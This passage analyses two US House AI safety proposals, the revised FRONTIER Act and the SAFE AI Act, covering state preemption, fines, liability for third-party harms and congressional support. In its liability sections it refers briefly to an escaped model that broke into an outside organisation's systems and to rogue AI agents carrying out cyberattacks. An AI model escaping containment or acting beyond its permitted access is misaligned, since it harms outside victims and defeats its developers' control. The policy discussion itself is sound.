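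State laws also protect against a federal government that stops enforcing its own law. Under a ceiling, an administration could leave the top job in the new Commerce office vacant, write empty framework requirements and license nobody, and the states could not fill the gap. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* raised a related danger. It called displacing named state laws "a bold bet" when the federal version might not survive review. If a court struck down the federal duties but left the preemption clause standing, companies would have neither set of rules to follow.

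Some of the opposition overstates what the states stood to lose. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, said that the June draft would trade away child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws "for nothing in return", as the Washington Examiner reported. The draft left laws on the use of AI alone, and most laws of those kinds concern use. It also offered independent checks that no state had in force. Haworth has a better point about laws that make a developer change the model itself, for instance to stop a chatbot encouraging self-harm, since those might count as regulating development. The July bill dealt with that by expressly protecting state laws for minors. (ARI still objected to its preemption of state safeguards.)

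The supporters of a single rule exaggerate too. The draft of the December order cited more than 1,000 state AI bills as a problem, but most bills never pass, and many of those cover subjects that neither House plan would address, such as political deepfakes or hiring software. The three state laws on catastrophic risk are much alike, and a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can send two reports in a week.

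The argument about engineers' time would become a good one if 20 states passed frontier laws with 20 different definitions of an incident. Congress could prepare for that without limiting what state laws can require. It could have the Commerce Department maintain a single reporting form that states could choose to accept, with room for any extra questions. A company would file once, and each state would keep its own deadline and power to act.

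On present evidence, a federal minimum is the better choice for reports, frameworks and audits, because it protects against a bad or unenforced federal law and the duplication adds little burden.

### Who decides which rule is stronger

If a federal minimum protects only stronger state laws, someone has to decide which laws are stronger, and the answer can depend on the company. A company that sells $600 million worth of AI a year and spends $300 million a year developing it counts as large in California and New York. Under the July bill it would be in the bottom tier and would not need a safety framework, because it has spent less than $1 billion over 36 months. Another company, with $100 million in sales and $2 billion in spending over three years, would be large under the July bill but not in those states.

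Penalties complicate the comparison further. IAPP noted that the June draft allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, while the state laws capped the total at between $1 million and $3 million. A company might take the slower federal deadline more seriously than a state's 24-hour deadline if the state's fine were small.

The comparison should therefore go duty by duty rather than law by law. California's deadline is longer than the July bill's, but California protects whistleblowers and the July bill doesn't. If a judge decided that the federal act was stronger overall and threw out SB 53, employees would lose that protection because Congress had set a shorter deadline for a different duty.

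Federal health-privacy rules already work roughly like this. They keep state laws that are "more stringent," which they define mainly as giving patients more privacy or more access to their own records. Lawyers still argue about particular cases, but the question they have to settle is clear. An AI law could define "stronger" as reaching more developers, covering more incidents, requiring an earlier report or giving an evaluator more access.

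Congress could instead let the Commerce Department decide whether a state law is weaker than the federal one. That would be quicker than waiting for lawsuits, but the decision could change with each administration, as it has for car emissions. California needs permission from the Environmental Protection Agency to set its own emissions standards. The first Trump administration withdrew that permission for greenhouse gases in 2019 and the Biden administration restored it in 2022, so carmakers had to plan around elections. A Commerce Department that opposed SB 53 could simply declare it weaker.

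For incident reports, SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal rule that is at least as strict as the state's own. A developer can then comply with California law by following the federal rule. This is a sensible way to avoid duplicate reports, and it lets California decide when a federal rule can replace its own. But if Commerce also had the power to decide, the two could disagree, and the developer would need a court to determine which decision applied.

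The federal act could let every state frontier rule stand unless a company could not obey both, for example because a state required it to publish security details that a federal order required it to keep secret. This would be simpler than deciding which rule is stronger, and courts are used to applying that test. Weaker state rules would remain in force but do little harm, and a state could repeal its own if the rule only gave it later copies of federal reports.

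A federal minimum works well for the FRONTIER Act, because most of its duties produce documents and a stricter state can require another document. It works less well for the SAFE AI Act. If federal evaluators find that a model meets the national safety standards, but California applies a stricter standard and forbids its release, the company could try to block Californian customers from an online service. It could not do that with open weights, so California's ban would in effect prevent their release everywhere.

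The argument for a national rule is most convincing for decisions on whether a model can be released. The sponsors could keep the federal minimum for reporting, audits and whistleblowers but make the federal decision on a model's release binding on the states. Jacobs would have to qualify her promise that states can adopt stronger protections, and states would reasonably want something in exchange, such as the right to see the test results and to ask a court to review a decision to allow a release.

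## Enforcement: penalties, courts and liability

Both plans depend on a company losing more by breaking the rules than by following them. The July FRONTIER bill relies on daily fines and court orders. The SAFE AI Act would also impose fines and make developers liable for some of the harm their models do to outsiders.

### Who could sue under the FRONTIER Act

The usual fine is "up to $1M per violation per day", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*. The US Attorney General has to sue for the fine because Commerce can't impose it. The Attorney General can also ask the judge for an injunction, which is an order to comply. State attorneys general who opt in to receive the companies' reports can sue for the same fine and injunction.

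| Breach of the July bill | Largest fine | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|
| A late incident report, a missing safety framework or audit, or failure to follow the framework | $1 million per violation per day | US Attorney General and opted-in states |
| Refusing an IVO access, missing a deadline to answer it, or misleading Commerce about its assessment | $1 million per violation per day | US Attorney General and opted-in states |
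| Running a frontier model without registering, or registering with false information | $10,000 per day | US Attorney General and opted-in states |
| Defying an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day | US Attorney General only |

A court order to stop running its frontier models would worry an unregistered large developer far more than the registration fine. The fine comes to $3.65 million a year, which the company could treat as a routine expense. But a large developer can't lawfully run a frontier model while unregistered, so a judge could order it to stop until it files the form.

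A state attorney general normally has to send the complaint to the federal government before suing. The US Attorney General can then join the case and appeal the result. If the US Attorney General sues first, no state can sue the same company over the same violations while that case is open. If the state sues first and the US Attorney General follows, the state's case stops and resumes only if the federal case ends without a binding decision on the merits.

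These rules save a company from fighting the same case in 20 courts. They also make it easy for an Attorney General to protect a company by filing a weak case and letting it drag on. Letting the states resume after a year without progress would close that loophole.

Investigation is a bigger weakness. The July bill gives Commerce a lot of reports but no power to subpoena documents or witnesses. An IVO can make referrals to the attorneys general only for violations of the section on IVOs, such as a refusal of access. If it discovered an incident that the company had hidden, it could describe the incident in its next assessment. The company would then have 30 days to send a copy to the US Attorney General and the opted-in states, but could redact sensitive details. The US Attorney General could ask for the full version.

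The House text also seems to contain a drafting mistake. Very large developers must keep their IVO reports for five years and show the government unredacted copies on request, but neither duty is on the list of breaches that lead to a fine. The list does include the subsection that lets state attorneys general opt in, even though that subsection requires nothing of developers. A judge could still order a company to hand over its reports, but a company that had destroyed them would face little penalty under this part of the bill.

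### What the company could say in its defense

Because the government has to go to court to collect a fine, the company would see the evidence, question witnesses and have a right to appeal. It could probably also demand a jury. In *Tull v. United States* (1987), a water-pollution case, the Supreme Court held that a defendant facing civil penalties has a right to have a jury decide whether he broke the law, though a judge can set the penalty.

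For most duties, the government wouldn't have to prove that the company meant to break the rules or was careless. But a false statement in a transparency report is a violation only if the company made it knowingly, and the bill excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

The bill gives the judge no criteria for choosing a fine below the maximum. Other federal laws list factors such as the seriousness of the violation, the defendant's record and the effect of the fine on its business. A similar list would make fines under this bill more predictable.

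Once the Attorney General shows that someone has violated an emergency order or is about to, the federal court in Washington must order compliance, even without the usual proof of irreparable harm. A company can't argue in that case that a final order was wrong; it must bring its own challenge. Anyone who willfully violates an order, or directs someone else to, faces up to 10 years in prison.

These rules are harshest for provisional orders. A company that ignored one for its full 45 days could owe $450 million for a single violation. If no final order followed, the company might have to pay without a court considering whether the provisional order was a mistake. In an emergency, it is reasonable to make a company obey an order before disputing it, but the company should be able to dispute the order before it has to pay.

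### What the November revision does to the fines

Only the July bill has penalty figures in statutory language. Even if the final text of Trahan's revision keeps those figures, companies could owe more, because the revision widens the duty to report incidents.

The new rule on incidents that a developer should have known about could be especially expensive. If the 72-hour reporting period starts when a competent company would have noticed the incident, daily fines could build up for months before the developer learns of it.

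A company that discovered on day 100 that it had missed an incident could owe up to $100 million, and reporting the incident would give the government the evidence, so some companies would be tempted to keep quiet. Congress could avoid this by charging a single fine for failing to notice an incident and starting the daily fines only once the company knows about it. Greatly reducing the fines for companies that come forward would also help.

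### Thirty days at $1 million a day

A company with annualized revenue of $50 billion that files one incident report 30 days late would face a fine of at most $30 million, at $1 million per day. That is 0.06 percent of a year's revenue, or a little over five hours' worth.

The same fine would be serious for a company that barely qualifies as a large developer. If the company had $50 million in revenue over three years, the fine would equal nearly two years' revenue, though such a company has also spent at least $1 billion on AI and presumably has rich investors. A flat maximum burdens the biggest companies least, even though they are the bill's main concern.

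A fine's deterrent effect also depends on how likely a company thinks it is to get caught. If the company sees a one-in-four chance of getting caught, the expected cost of hiding the incident is $7.5 million. If hiding it protects a product launch worth $20 million, the company gains on average. The fine would have to exceed $80 million to make reporting the incident cheaper than hiding it.

This calculation assumes a single violation. If the company had also released two models without transparency reports and failed to follow its safety framework, it would have four violations, and 30 days of them could cost $120 million, only 0.24 percent of revenue. Reaching 1 percent in 30 days would take 17 simultaneous violations. The total would also depend on how a judge counts violations, since a safeguard missing from three models could be one violation or three.

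The sums also leave out fines for disobeying court orders. A company that disobeys an injunction is in contempt of court, and the judge can keep raising the fines past $1 million a day until it complies, so a rich company can't simply pay to keep breaking the law.

That is a good answer to the complaint that the fines are too small, as long as the government knows about the violation. It doesn't help with hidden violations, because no judge can order a company to report an incident that nobody outside the company knows about. For those, the fine has to be large enough to make up for the low chance of detection.

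The simplest fix is to tie the maximum to revenue. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, which for this company would be $1.5 billion. Congress could keep the $1 million daily maximum for smaller developers and add one based on a percentage of revenue for the largest. Still, $30 million is at least ten times the maximum under any of the three state frontier laws, so the July bill is not especially lenient by American standards.

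### Fines under the SAFE AI Act

Rep. Sara Jacobs promised "civil penalties for violations" when the sponsors released their outline, but her office's announcement gave no amounts. The penalties would need to be higher than the July bill's, because breaking this act could be much more profitable. A company saves little by filing a report late, but it could make a great deal of money by releasing a model that fails the government's safety standards.

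If that model brought in a tenth of the revenue of a $50 billion company, it would earn about $13.7 million a day. A fine of $1 million a day would take only a small share of that, and even $10 million a day would leave some revenue. For violations like this, enforcement would have to rely on the Secretary's power to block the release, backed by a court order.

The SAFE AI Act should be better at catching violations because government evaluators working inside a company would see many of them firsthand. The evaluators could also testify against the company about what they saw, so staff may become more guarded around them.

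The Justice Department normally represents federal agencies in court, so the Attorney General would probably bring these cases unless the act gave Commerce the power to sue. The sponsors might prefer to let Commerce impose fines itself, which would be faster. But in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use in-house judges to fine someone for fraud, because the defendant had a right to a jury. The ruling might not apply to AI safety rules, which are not much like fraud. Going to court would avoid that question and would easily keep the sponsors' promise of "due process".

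### Who pays when a model harms an outsider

Fines go to the government, so they don't compensate a hospital if a runaway model wrecks its computers. The December draft of the SAFE AI Act has what Hashim and colleagues call "an ambitious liability regime", which would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

A third party here is a person or organization outside the deal between the developer and its customers, such as the organization whose systems an escaped model reached in July. That organization had not agreed to let the model in, and current law gives it only awkward ways to recover its losses.

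The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets victims sue, but it covers people who intentionally break into computers. When a model breaks in on its own, there may be no such person. The victim could sue the developer for negligence instead, but would have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and most of the evidence would be in the developer's files. Many states also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, which hacking victims often suffer.

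How much the draft would help victims depends mostly on whether they still have to prove carelessness. Strict liability removes that requirement. For example, a demolition company whose explosives break a neighbor's windows has to pay, however careful it was. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) makes the general case for applying this rule to AI, arguing that it would shift the risk from society to the companies seeking vast revenues.

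Strict liability also suits "unintended" actions better, since a careful developer can still produce a model that does something nobody wanted. The victim would have to show only that the model caused the loss. Even that could be hard, because an AI system that breaks into a network may leave no evidence that identifies it. Mandatory incident reports would help, if victims could get them.

The FRONTIER Act has nothing comparable. The July bill preserves state laws that apply to everyone, so victims could still sue for negligence, but it gives them no new claim against a developer. It also exempts Commerce's copies of the IVO reports from public-records requests, so victims would have only the redacted versions until a court ordered the company to produce more.

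Trahan has dealt with liability in a separate bill, the CLAIM Act. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). If Congress passed it along with the FRONTIER Act, the combination would be closer to the SAFE AI Act, but Congress could easily pass one without the other.

### When someone else has changed the model

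Liability is harder to assign when other people have altered the model. A customer may have trained it further or connected it to new tools, and someone who downloaded an open-weight model may have removed its safeguards. If the altered model then attacks a bank, the original developer will say it was no longer the same product.

The usual rule for defective products partly supports the developer. A manufacturer generally isn't liable for an injury caused by a substantial change someone made to the product after it was sold. Some states make an exception for changes the manufacturer should have foreseen. Developers of open-weight models know that people will remove the safeguards, so that exception could make them liable for almost any harm their models cause.

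A fairer rule would make the developer pay if the original model would have done the same thing, and make whoever later changed the model pay if the attack was possible only because of that change. The developer should have to prove that the change was to blame, because it understands the model far better than the victim does.

The act would also have to separate accidents from crimes. If a criminal tells a model to break into a bank, the criminal intends the attack but the developer doesn't. A broad reading of "unintended" would make the developer liable for every crime committed with its model. A narrower reading would cover only actions that neither the developer nor the user wanted, which seems closer to what happened in July.

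Several senators from both parties have gone further, calling for the makers and users of advanced models to be held civilly and criminally liable for the models' misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argued that liability would give companies more reason to combat harms such as cyberattacks by rogue AI agents.

That argument is also the main answer to the objection that liability is too broad. Developers can fairly complain that strict liability would make them pay for accidents that no amount of care could have prevented, and that a small company might not survive one lawsuit. But someone has to bear the loss, and the victim had even less chance of preventing it. A billion-dollar judgment would cost the developer about 33 times as much as the $30 million fine, giving the developer a much stronger reason to test its containment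 properly.

The complaint is stronger when a developer can't get insurance. Congress faced this problem with nuclear power in 1957, when it passed the Price-Anderson Act, which requires plant operators to carry insurance and caps what they owe after an accident. A similar arrangement for AI would keep smaller developers in business and ensure that victims got some compensation. It would also give insurers a reason to inspect the models. The cap would have to be high, though, or the largest developers would go back to treating an accident as a minor expense.

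## Which lawmakers and factions back each proposal

By December 4, 2026, only four House members had publicly put their names to the November proposals. Trahan had put her name to the revised FRONTIER Act, and Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer had put theirs to the SAFE AI Act. Nobody has formally introduced either proposal, so "sponsor" in this table means a member who has published one under their own name.

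| Position in early December 2026 | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (D) | Jacobs (D), Beyer (D), Maloy (R) |
| Other members who have stated support | None announced | None announced |
| Members in talks | Obernolte (R), according to Trahan | None announced |
| Stated opponents | None announced | None announced |
| No stated position, though active in the debate over AI law | Franklin (R), Houchin (R), Roy (R), Peters (D), Subramanyam (D), Lieu (D), Foushee (D), Gottheimer (D), and the three SAFE AI Act sponsors | The same first eight, plus Obernolte and Trahan |

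The table has so few entries partly because the proposals are new, and many members won't commit until they know exactly what they would be supporting.

### The sponsors and their reasons

All six sponsors of the July bill sit on at least one of the two House committees that received it: Energy and Commerce, and Science, Space, and Technology. Only one of the three SAFE AI Act sponsors, Beyer, sits on either committee.

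| Member | Party and state | Plan | Relevant committee seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Obernolte | Republican, California | July bill | Energy and Commerce; Science |
| Lori Trahan | Democrat, Massachusetts | July bill and its revision | Energy and Commerce |
| Scott Franklin | Republican, Florida | July bill | Science; Appropriations |
| Erin Houchin | Republican, Indiana | July bill | Energy and Commerce; Rules |
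| Scott Peters | Democrat, California | July bill | Energy and Commerce |
| Suhas Subramanyam | Democrat, Virginia | July bill | Science |
| Sara Jacobs | Democrat, California | SAFE AI Act | Armed Services; Foreign Affairs |
| Don Beyer | Democrat, Virginia | SAFE AI Act | Science |
| Celeste Maloy | Republican, Utah | SAFE AI Act | Appropriations |

None of Trahan's four other cosponsors from July has publicly endorsed the revision. Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act "the only bipartisan bill right now", which implies that the two Republicans, Franklin and Houchin, are not formal backers of Trahan's new version. The two Democrats, Peters and Subramanyam, were not part of the November announcement.

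The four gave different reasons for backing the July bill, in statements that Jay Obernolte's office published. Franklin wanted to spare smaller companies "unnecessary federal red tape". Houchin thought the public should hear about accidents like the one that week, and argued that "innovation and guardrails are not opposites". Peters said he had supported the June draft so that the sponsors could improve it, and that they had. He also liked the July bill's uniform standards.

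Subramanyam, the most alarmed, called the situation "a four-alarm fire". He considered the bill imperfect but wanted something that "can actually pass this Congress and get signed into law". Trahan's revision gives up some of the uniformity that Peters praised, and it came too late to have much chance of becoming law in this Congress, as Subramanyam wanted. Either man could still support it.

Trahan has made her case more urgently since July, saying in a statement welcoming a new endorsement that "Congress needs to act before the next major incident".

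Jacobs said of the SAFE AI Act in November that she wanted rules under which "Americans' safety never depends on a company's promise". Beyer cited recent incidents and warnings from experts, and Maloy wanted outside checks that left Utah free to act. Maloy's seat on the Appropriations Committee could help, because the committee sets CAISI's funding and the act would require CAISI to have far more money.

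### Obernolte's position

Obernolte is the Republican whose decision matters most to the revised FRONTIER Act. He has a master's degree in AI, he led the House's bipartisan AI task force in 2024, and he is the lead sponsor of H.R. 9925. Trahan has said that she is still in talks with him, according to Hashim and colleagues, but he hasn't formally signed on to the new version. Obernolte doesn't seem to have commented publicly on the revision.

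He did explain why he supported the earlier texts. In a June statement carried by Roll Call, he called the discussion draft a step toward "a clear federal framework that promotes innovation". In July he said that regulation had to keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation", and that the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk while giving developers "clear rules of the road". He didn't mention state laws in his July statement, but the rest of the announcement promised a uniform national standard.

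He had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, so it was plainly a large part of what he wanted. To back the revision, he would have to support federal duties on AI companies without getting the single national rule in exchange. The talks could still produce a partial trade. For example, Congress could let one federal incident report satisfy every state while leaving stronger state audits in place.

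Trahan would need a committee or the full House to amend H.R. 9925 to replace its text with her revision. She could instead introduce the revision as a new bill, with or without him.

### The September letter

Two months before the plans came out, members of both camps signed the same letter. On September 16, Trahan and Beyer led a group of ten members who asked House leaders to respond urgently to recent AI incidents, which they called "warning shots". *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists seven Democrats and three Republicans as signers.

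| Signers of the September letter | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors of the July bill | Trahan | Obernolte, Franklin |
| Later sponsors of the SAFE AI Act | Beyer, Jacobs | None |
| Sponsors of neither | Ted Lieu (California), Gabe Amo (Rhode Island), Valerie Foushee (North Carolina), Veronica Escobar (Texas) | Brian Fitzpatrick (Pennsylvania) |

Half the signers had sponsored the July bill or would later sponsor the SAFE AI Act. Six of them, Obernolte, Lieu, Franklin, Beyer, Jacobs and Foushee, had served together on the 2024 AI task force. Maloy, Houchin, Peters and Subramanyam didn't sign.

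The letter asked leaders to move the "dozens of bipartisan bills" that committees had already sent to the House, as well as bipartisan legislation that members had prepared in recent months and that committees were ready to consider. The July bill fits the second description. Trahan's office promoted that bill in the same announcement, but the passages the office quoted from the letter don't name any bill.

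This is good evidence that the two camps agreed on the need to act quickly and could work together. It is not evidence that Beyer supports private auditors or that Obernolte supports government evaluators, and it doesn't show what Lieu, Amo, Foushee, Escobar or Fitzpatrick think of either November plan.

### Republicans divided over the states

Obernolte, Franklin and Houchin all sponsored a bill with a single national standard. They associate a single national rule with a light burden on business.

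Other Republicans put state authority first. In June, Chip Roy objected to federal preemption itself, calling it a non-starter. Maloy gave three reasons for backing the SAFE AI Act, one of which was that it leaves room for state safeguards.

Both November plans remove the feature Roy objected to, but they would also set up a federal regulator with power over private companies, and he hasn't said what he thinks of that. A conservative who wants Washington to leave Texas alone may also want it to leave AI companies alone, so Roy can't be counted as a likely supporter of Maloy's bill.

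Rep. Nathaniel Moran, another Texas Republican, argued in an op-ed listed by Hashim and colleagues that Republicans who want to win in 2028 should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let America move fast. Members of either Republican group could accept that advice. It would move some of them toward supporting a bill, though the summary of his argument doesn't indicate which one.

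### Democrats who rejected the June draft

The sharpest early criticism from Trahan's own party came from Lieu, Foushee and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, the co-chairs of the House Democrats' commission on AI. On the day the June draft came out, they wrote in the *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". They thanked Obernolte and Trahan for the bipartisan effort but said they did not support the draft "as it currently stands".

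That last phrase left room for a better version, and three months later Lieu and Foushee signed a letter with both of the bill's sponsors. But the co-chairs objected to more than preemption, so restoring state authority wouldn't necessarily satisfy them.

Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the top Democrat on Energy and Commerce, also belongs to the commission. When it began its work, before the June draft existed, he said Congress should avoid "blanket moratoriums" and learn from what state and local governments were doing (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission*). His statement is fairly clear on state laws but leaves open whether the government or private auditors should test the models.

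The SAFE AI Act's promise to the states is consistent with the positions of Beyer and Jacobs, who opposed White House pressure on the states well before November. They introduced the House version of the GUARDRAILS Act with Lieu, Doris Matsui of California and April McClain Delaney of Maryland, according to the office of Sen. Brian Schatz, who sponsored it in the Senate. Maui Now reported that the bill would block President Trump's December 2025 order so that states wouldn't lose federal money for passing AI safeguards.

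### The White House

In a news release quoted by Maui Now, the White House said that its AI framework "can succeed only if it is applied uniformly across the United States". It argued that conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation and the country's ability to lead in AI.

The White House has announced no position on either November plan. Both plans contradict its stated principle on state laws. They are closer to its position on outside testing, which it can't easily oppose after telling developers to hire auditors.

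It might object more to the July bill's limits on informal action by the president, if Trahan keeps them.

### AI safety groups

Several safety groups warmed to the FRONTIER Act between June and July. Charlie Bullock of LawAI judged the June draft harmful on balance because of its preemption clause, but seven weeks later he called the July bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he said it still had flaws. Nathan Calvin of Encode called it "very much a step in the right direction". Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, thought it was "actually worth going for", especially because outside evaluation could show what companies do with models internally.

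Rep. Lori Trahan's office chose all three statements for a collection promoting the bill. The collection includes some reservations. AVERI, which promotes independent audits, wanted Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which isn't in the collection, thought the July bill was better than the June draft but still needed critical changes.

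Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, defended the June draft's use of private auditors but told the Washington Examiner that "the states should continue to lead on AI protections".

Trahan's revision addresses much of this criticism by leaving stronger state laws alone and strengthening the audits. But these groups were judging the June and July texts, so their statements are not endorsements of the revision, let alone of the SAFE AI Act. A group that liked the July bill might think the revision improves it, but might also worry that the changes aren't worth losing Obernolte.

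### AI companies and their trade groups

The September announcement listed "industry stakeholders" among those who had endorsed the July bill, but the statements of praise that Trahan's office published in July include none from a company that builds frontier models or a trade association that represents one. The closest to an industry supporter among them is Fathom, which promotes the market for independent verifiers that the bill would create.

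In June NetChoice's policy director, Patrick Hedger, complained of an "aggressive auditing regime". Trahan's revision would make the auditing more intrusive, and the SAFE AI Act would add government testers, so NetChoice could easily make the same complaint about both. It would still have to weigh that complaint against the benefit of having a federal law.

The Chamber of Progress coalition asked the new Congress for AI safety standards after the election, two weeks before either House plan appeared. According to Dille, it also wants more attention to consumer protection and to people's access to the benefits of technology. Anthropic has its own draft bill, which it has promised to revise.

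Companies have good reasons to stay quiet for now. Endorsing a plan weakens a developer's leverage to change the text, and a developer looks irresponsible if it attacks a safety bill soon after a widely reported accident. Companies' lobbyists can make the same points to committee staff in private.

Campaign money from both sides will also matter to members deciding in 2027 whether to sponsor either plan. Irwin, one of Hashim's coauthors, has found that AI-related campaign spending in 2028 is likely to far exceed spending in the midterms.

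### Unions and consumer groups

Labor leaders were among the harshest critics of the June draft. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, and Sara Nelson, president of the Association of Flight Attendants, responded with a "hard no". In a joint statement quoted by the Washington Examiner, they called the draft "a giveaway to the AI industry" at workers' expense and said it would block responsible state laws.

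The November proposals drop the part about state laws. But the unions also talked about workers, and the sponsors' published materials address catastrophic risk rather than jobs. Even a union that considers both proposals harmless may have little reason to campaign for either.

J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected that without federal workers to enforce the June draft, "it's just words on paper". The same objection applies to both November plans unless Congress pays for the staff they need.

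Public Knowledge is the clearest case of a group that changed sides. It opposed the June draft because the preemption clause would have stopped states from passing even light transparency rules. After the sponsors narrowed the clause, the group's senior policy counsel, Nicholas Garcia, called the July bill "the best proposal (so far)". *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, attributes the change to the sponsors listening to criticism. That account flatters Trahan, who is one of the sponsors, but the sequence of events supports it.

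Garcia said "so far" in the summer, when there were fewer serious proposals to compare. Public Knowledge could now prefer the revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act or neither.

### From committee to the House floor

In July, the House referred H.R. 9925 to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *US HB9925* (2026), listed no further action as of September, so it is unlikely that either committee had approved the bill over the summer.

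A new version of the FRONTIER Act would probably go to the same two committees. The SAFE AI Act probably would too, because it gives powers to the Commerce Department and relies on CAISI, whose parent agency falls under the Science Committee. Its liability rules could also send it to the Judiciary Committee. Each additional committee can ask for changes, but the Speaker can set a deadline for its review.

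Congress has almost no time to pass either proposal before its term ends on January 3, 2027. The usual shortcut is to attach a bill to one that Congress has to pass, such as a spending bill, but leaders would have to accept a text that few members have read. Even if Congress passed one of the proposals in the last days of December, the president could block it by leaving it unsigned after Congress adjourned, and Congress could not override him.

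The sponsors will have to start again in January, when Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach the floor. When a party takes control of the House, its senior member on each committee usually becomes chair. The senior Democrats are Pallone on Energy and Commerce and Zoe Lofgren of California on Science. Lofgren also belongs to the Democratic commission.

The sponsors can't assume that Lofgren will want the stronger bill as chair just because she is a Democrat. In 2024 she publicly opposed SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models that was stricter than the law the state later adopted. She may have changed her mind, since much has happened in AI since then.

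A bill needs 218 votes to pass the House if every member votes. Democrats could pass either plan there without Republican votes if they stayed united, but having two Democratic plans with different regulators makes unity harder. Committee chairs could choose one plan, merge the two or write their own.

### Sixty senators and a president

The Senate is a much bigger obstacle. Most bills need 60 votes there to end debate, so Democrats will need Republican votes despite their new majority. Budget bills can pass with a simple majority, but their provisions have to be mainly about spending or revenue. Congress might fund CAISI that way, but it could hardly create safety standards or powers to halt a model in a budget bill.

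The November change on state laws could lose the sponsors some Republican votes. Leaving state laws alone makes a bill more acceptable to House Democrats, but Republicans who want a national rule might have accepted new federal powers in exchange for overriding those laws. The loss may be smaller than it looks. In 2025 nearly every Republican senator voted to remove the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, so more than a few will tolerate state regulation. It is much less certain that ten or so of them would also vote for a strong federal regulator.

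In September, Semafor described talks among Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the Senate majority leader, as the only viable route to a law before 2027. Klobuchar wanted "commonsense guardrails", while Cruz spoke of catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. Both House plans cover more than those two threats. If Republican senators insisted on Cruz's narrower focus, the House sponsors would have to decide whether to accept a narrower law.

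The House and Senate must also pass identical text, so either House plan will need Senate allies or a compromise with a Senate bill. Democrats Brian Schatz of Hawaii, Mark Warner of Virginia and Andy Kim of New Jersey have their own Senate bill. Schatz and Kim both sponsored the GUARDRAILS Act, which gives them a shared history with Jacobs and Beyer on state authority. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) describes his broader agenda, a separate July package on infrastructure, workers, national security and other subjects. Warner may want a safety bill to include parts of that package, which could attract more votes but could also make the bill as unwieldy as the June draft.

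Sen. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, has proposed a select committee, a temporary panel formed to deal with one subject. Such panels usually hold hearings and make recommendations, and they can approve bills only if the chamber gives them that power. That power could let an AI bill avoid passing through several committees with competing interests. Otherwise, Congress might spend months on hearings and then send the bill to the regular committees anyway. Senators could also use the panel's report as a reason to delay acting on the House proposals.

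If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. No bill could reach those numbers without a large share of the Republicans in Congress. Trump could therefore ask for a single national rule in exchange for his signature, which would return the sponsors to the bargain that Obernolte and Trahan made in June.
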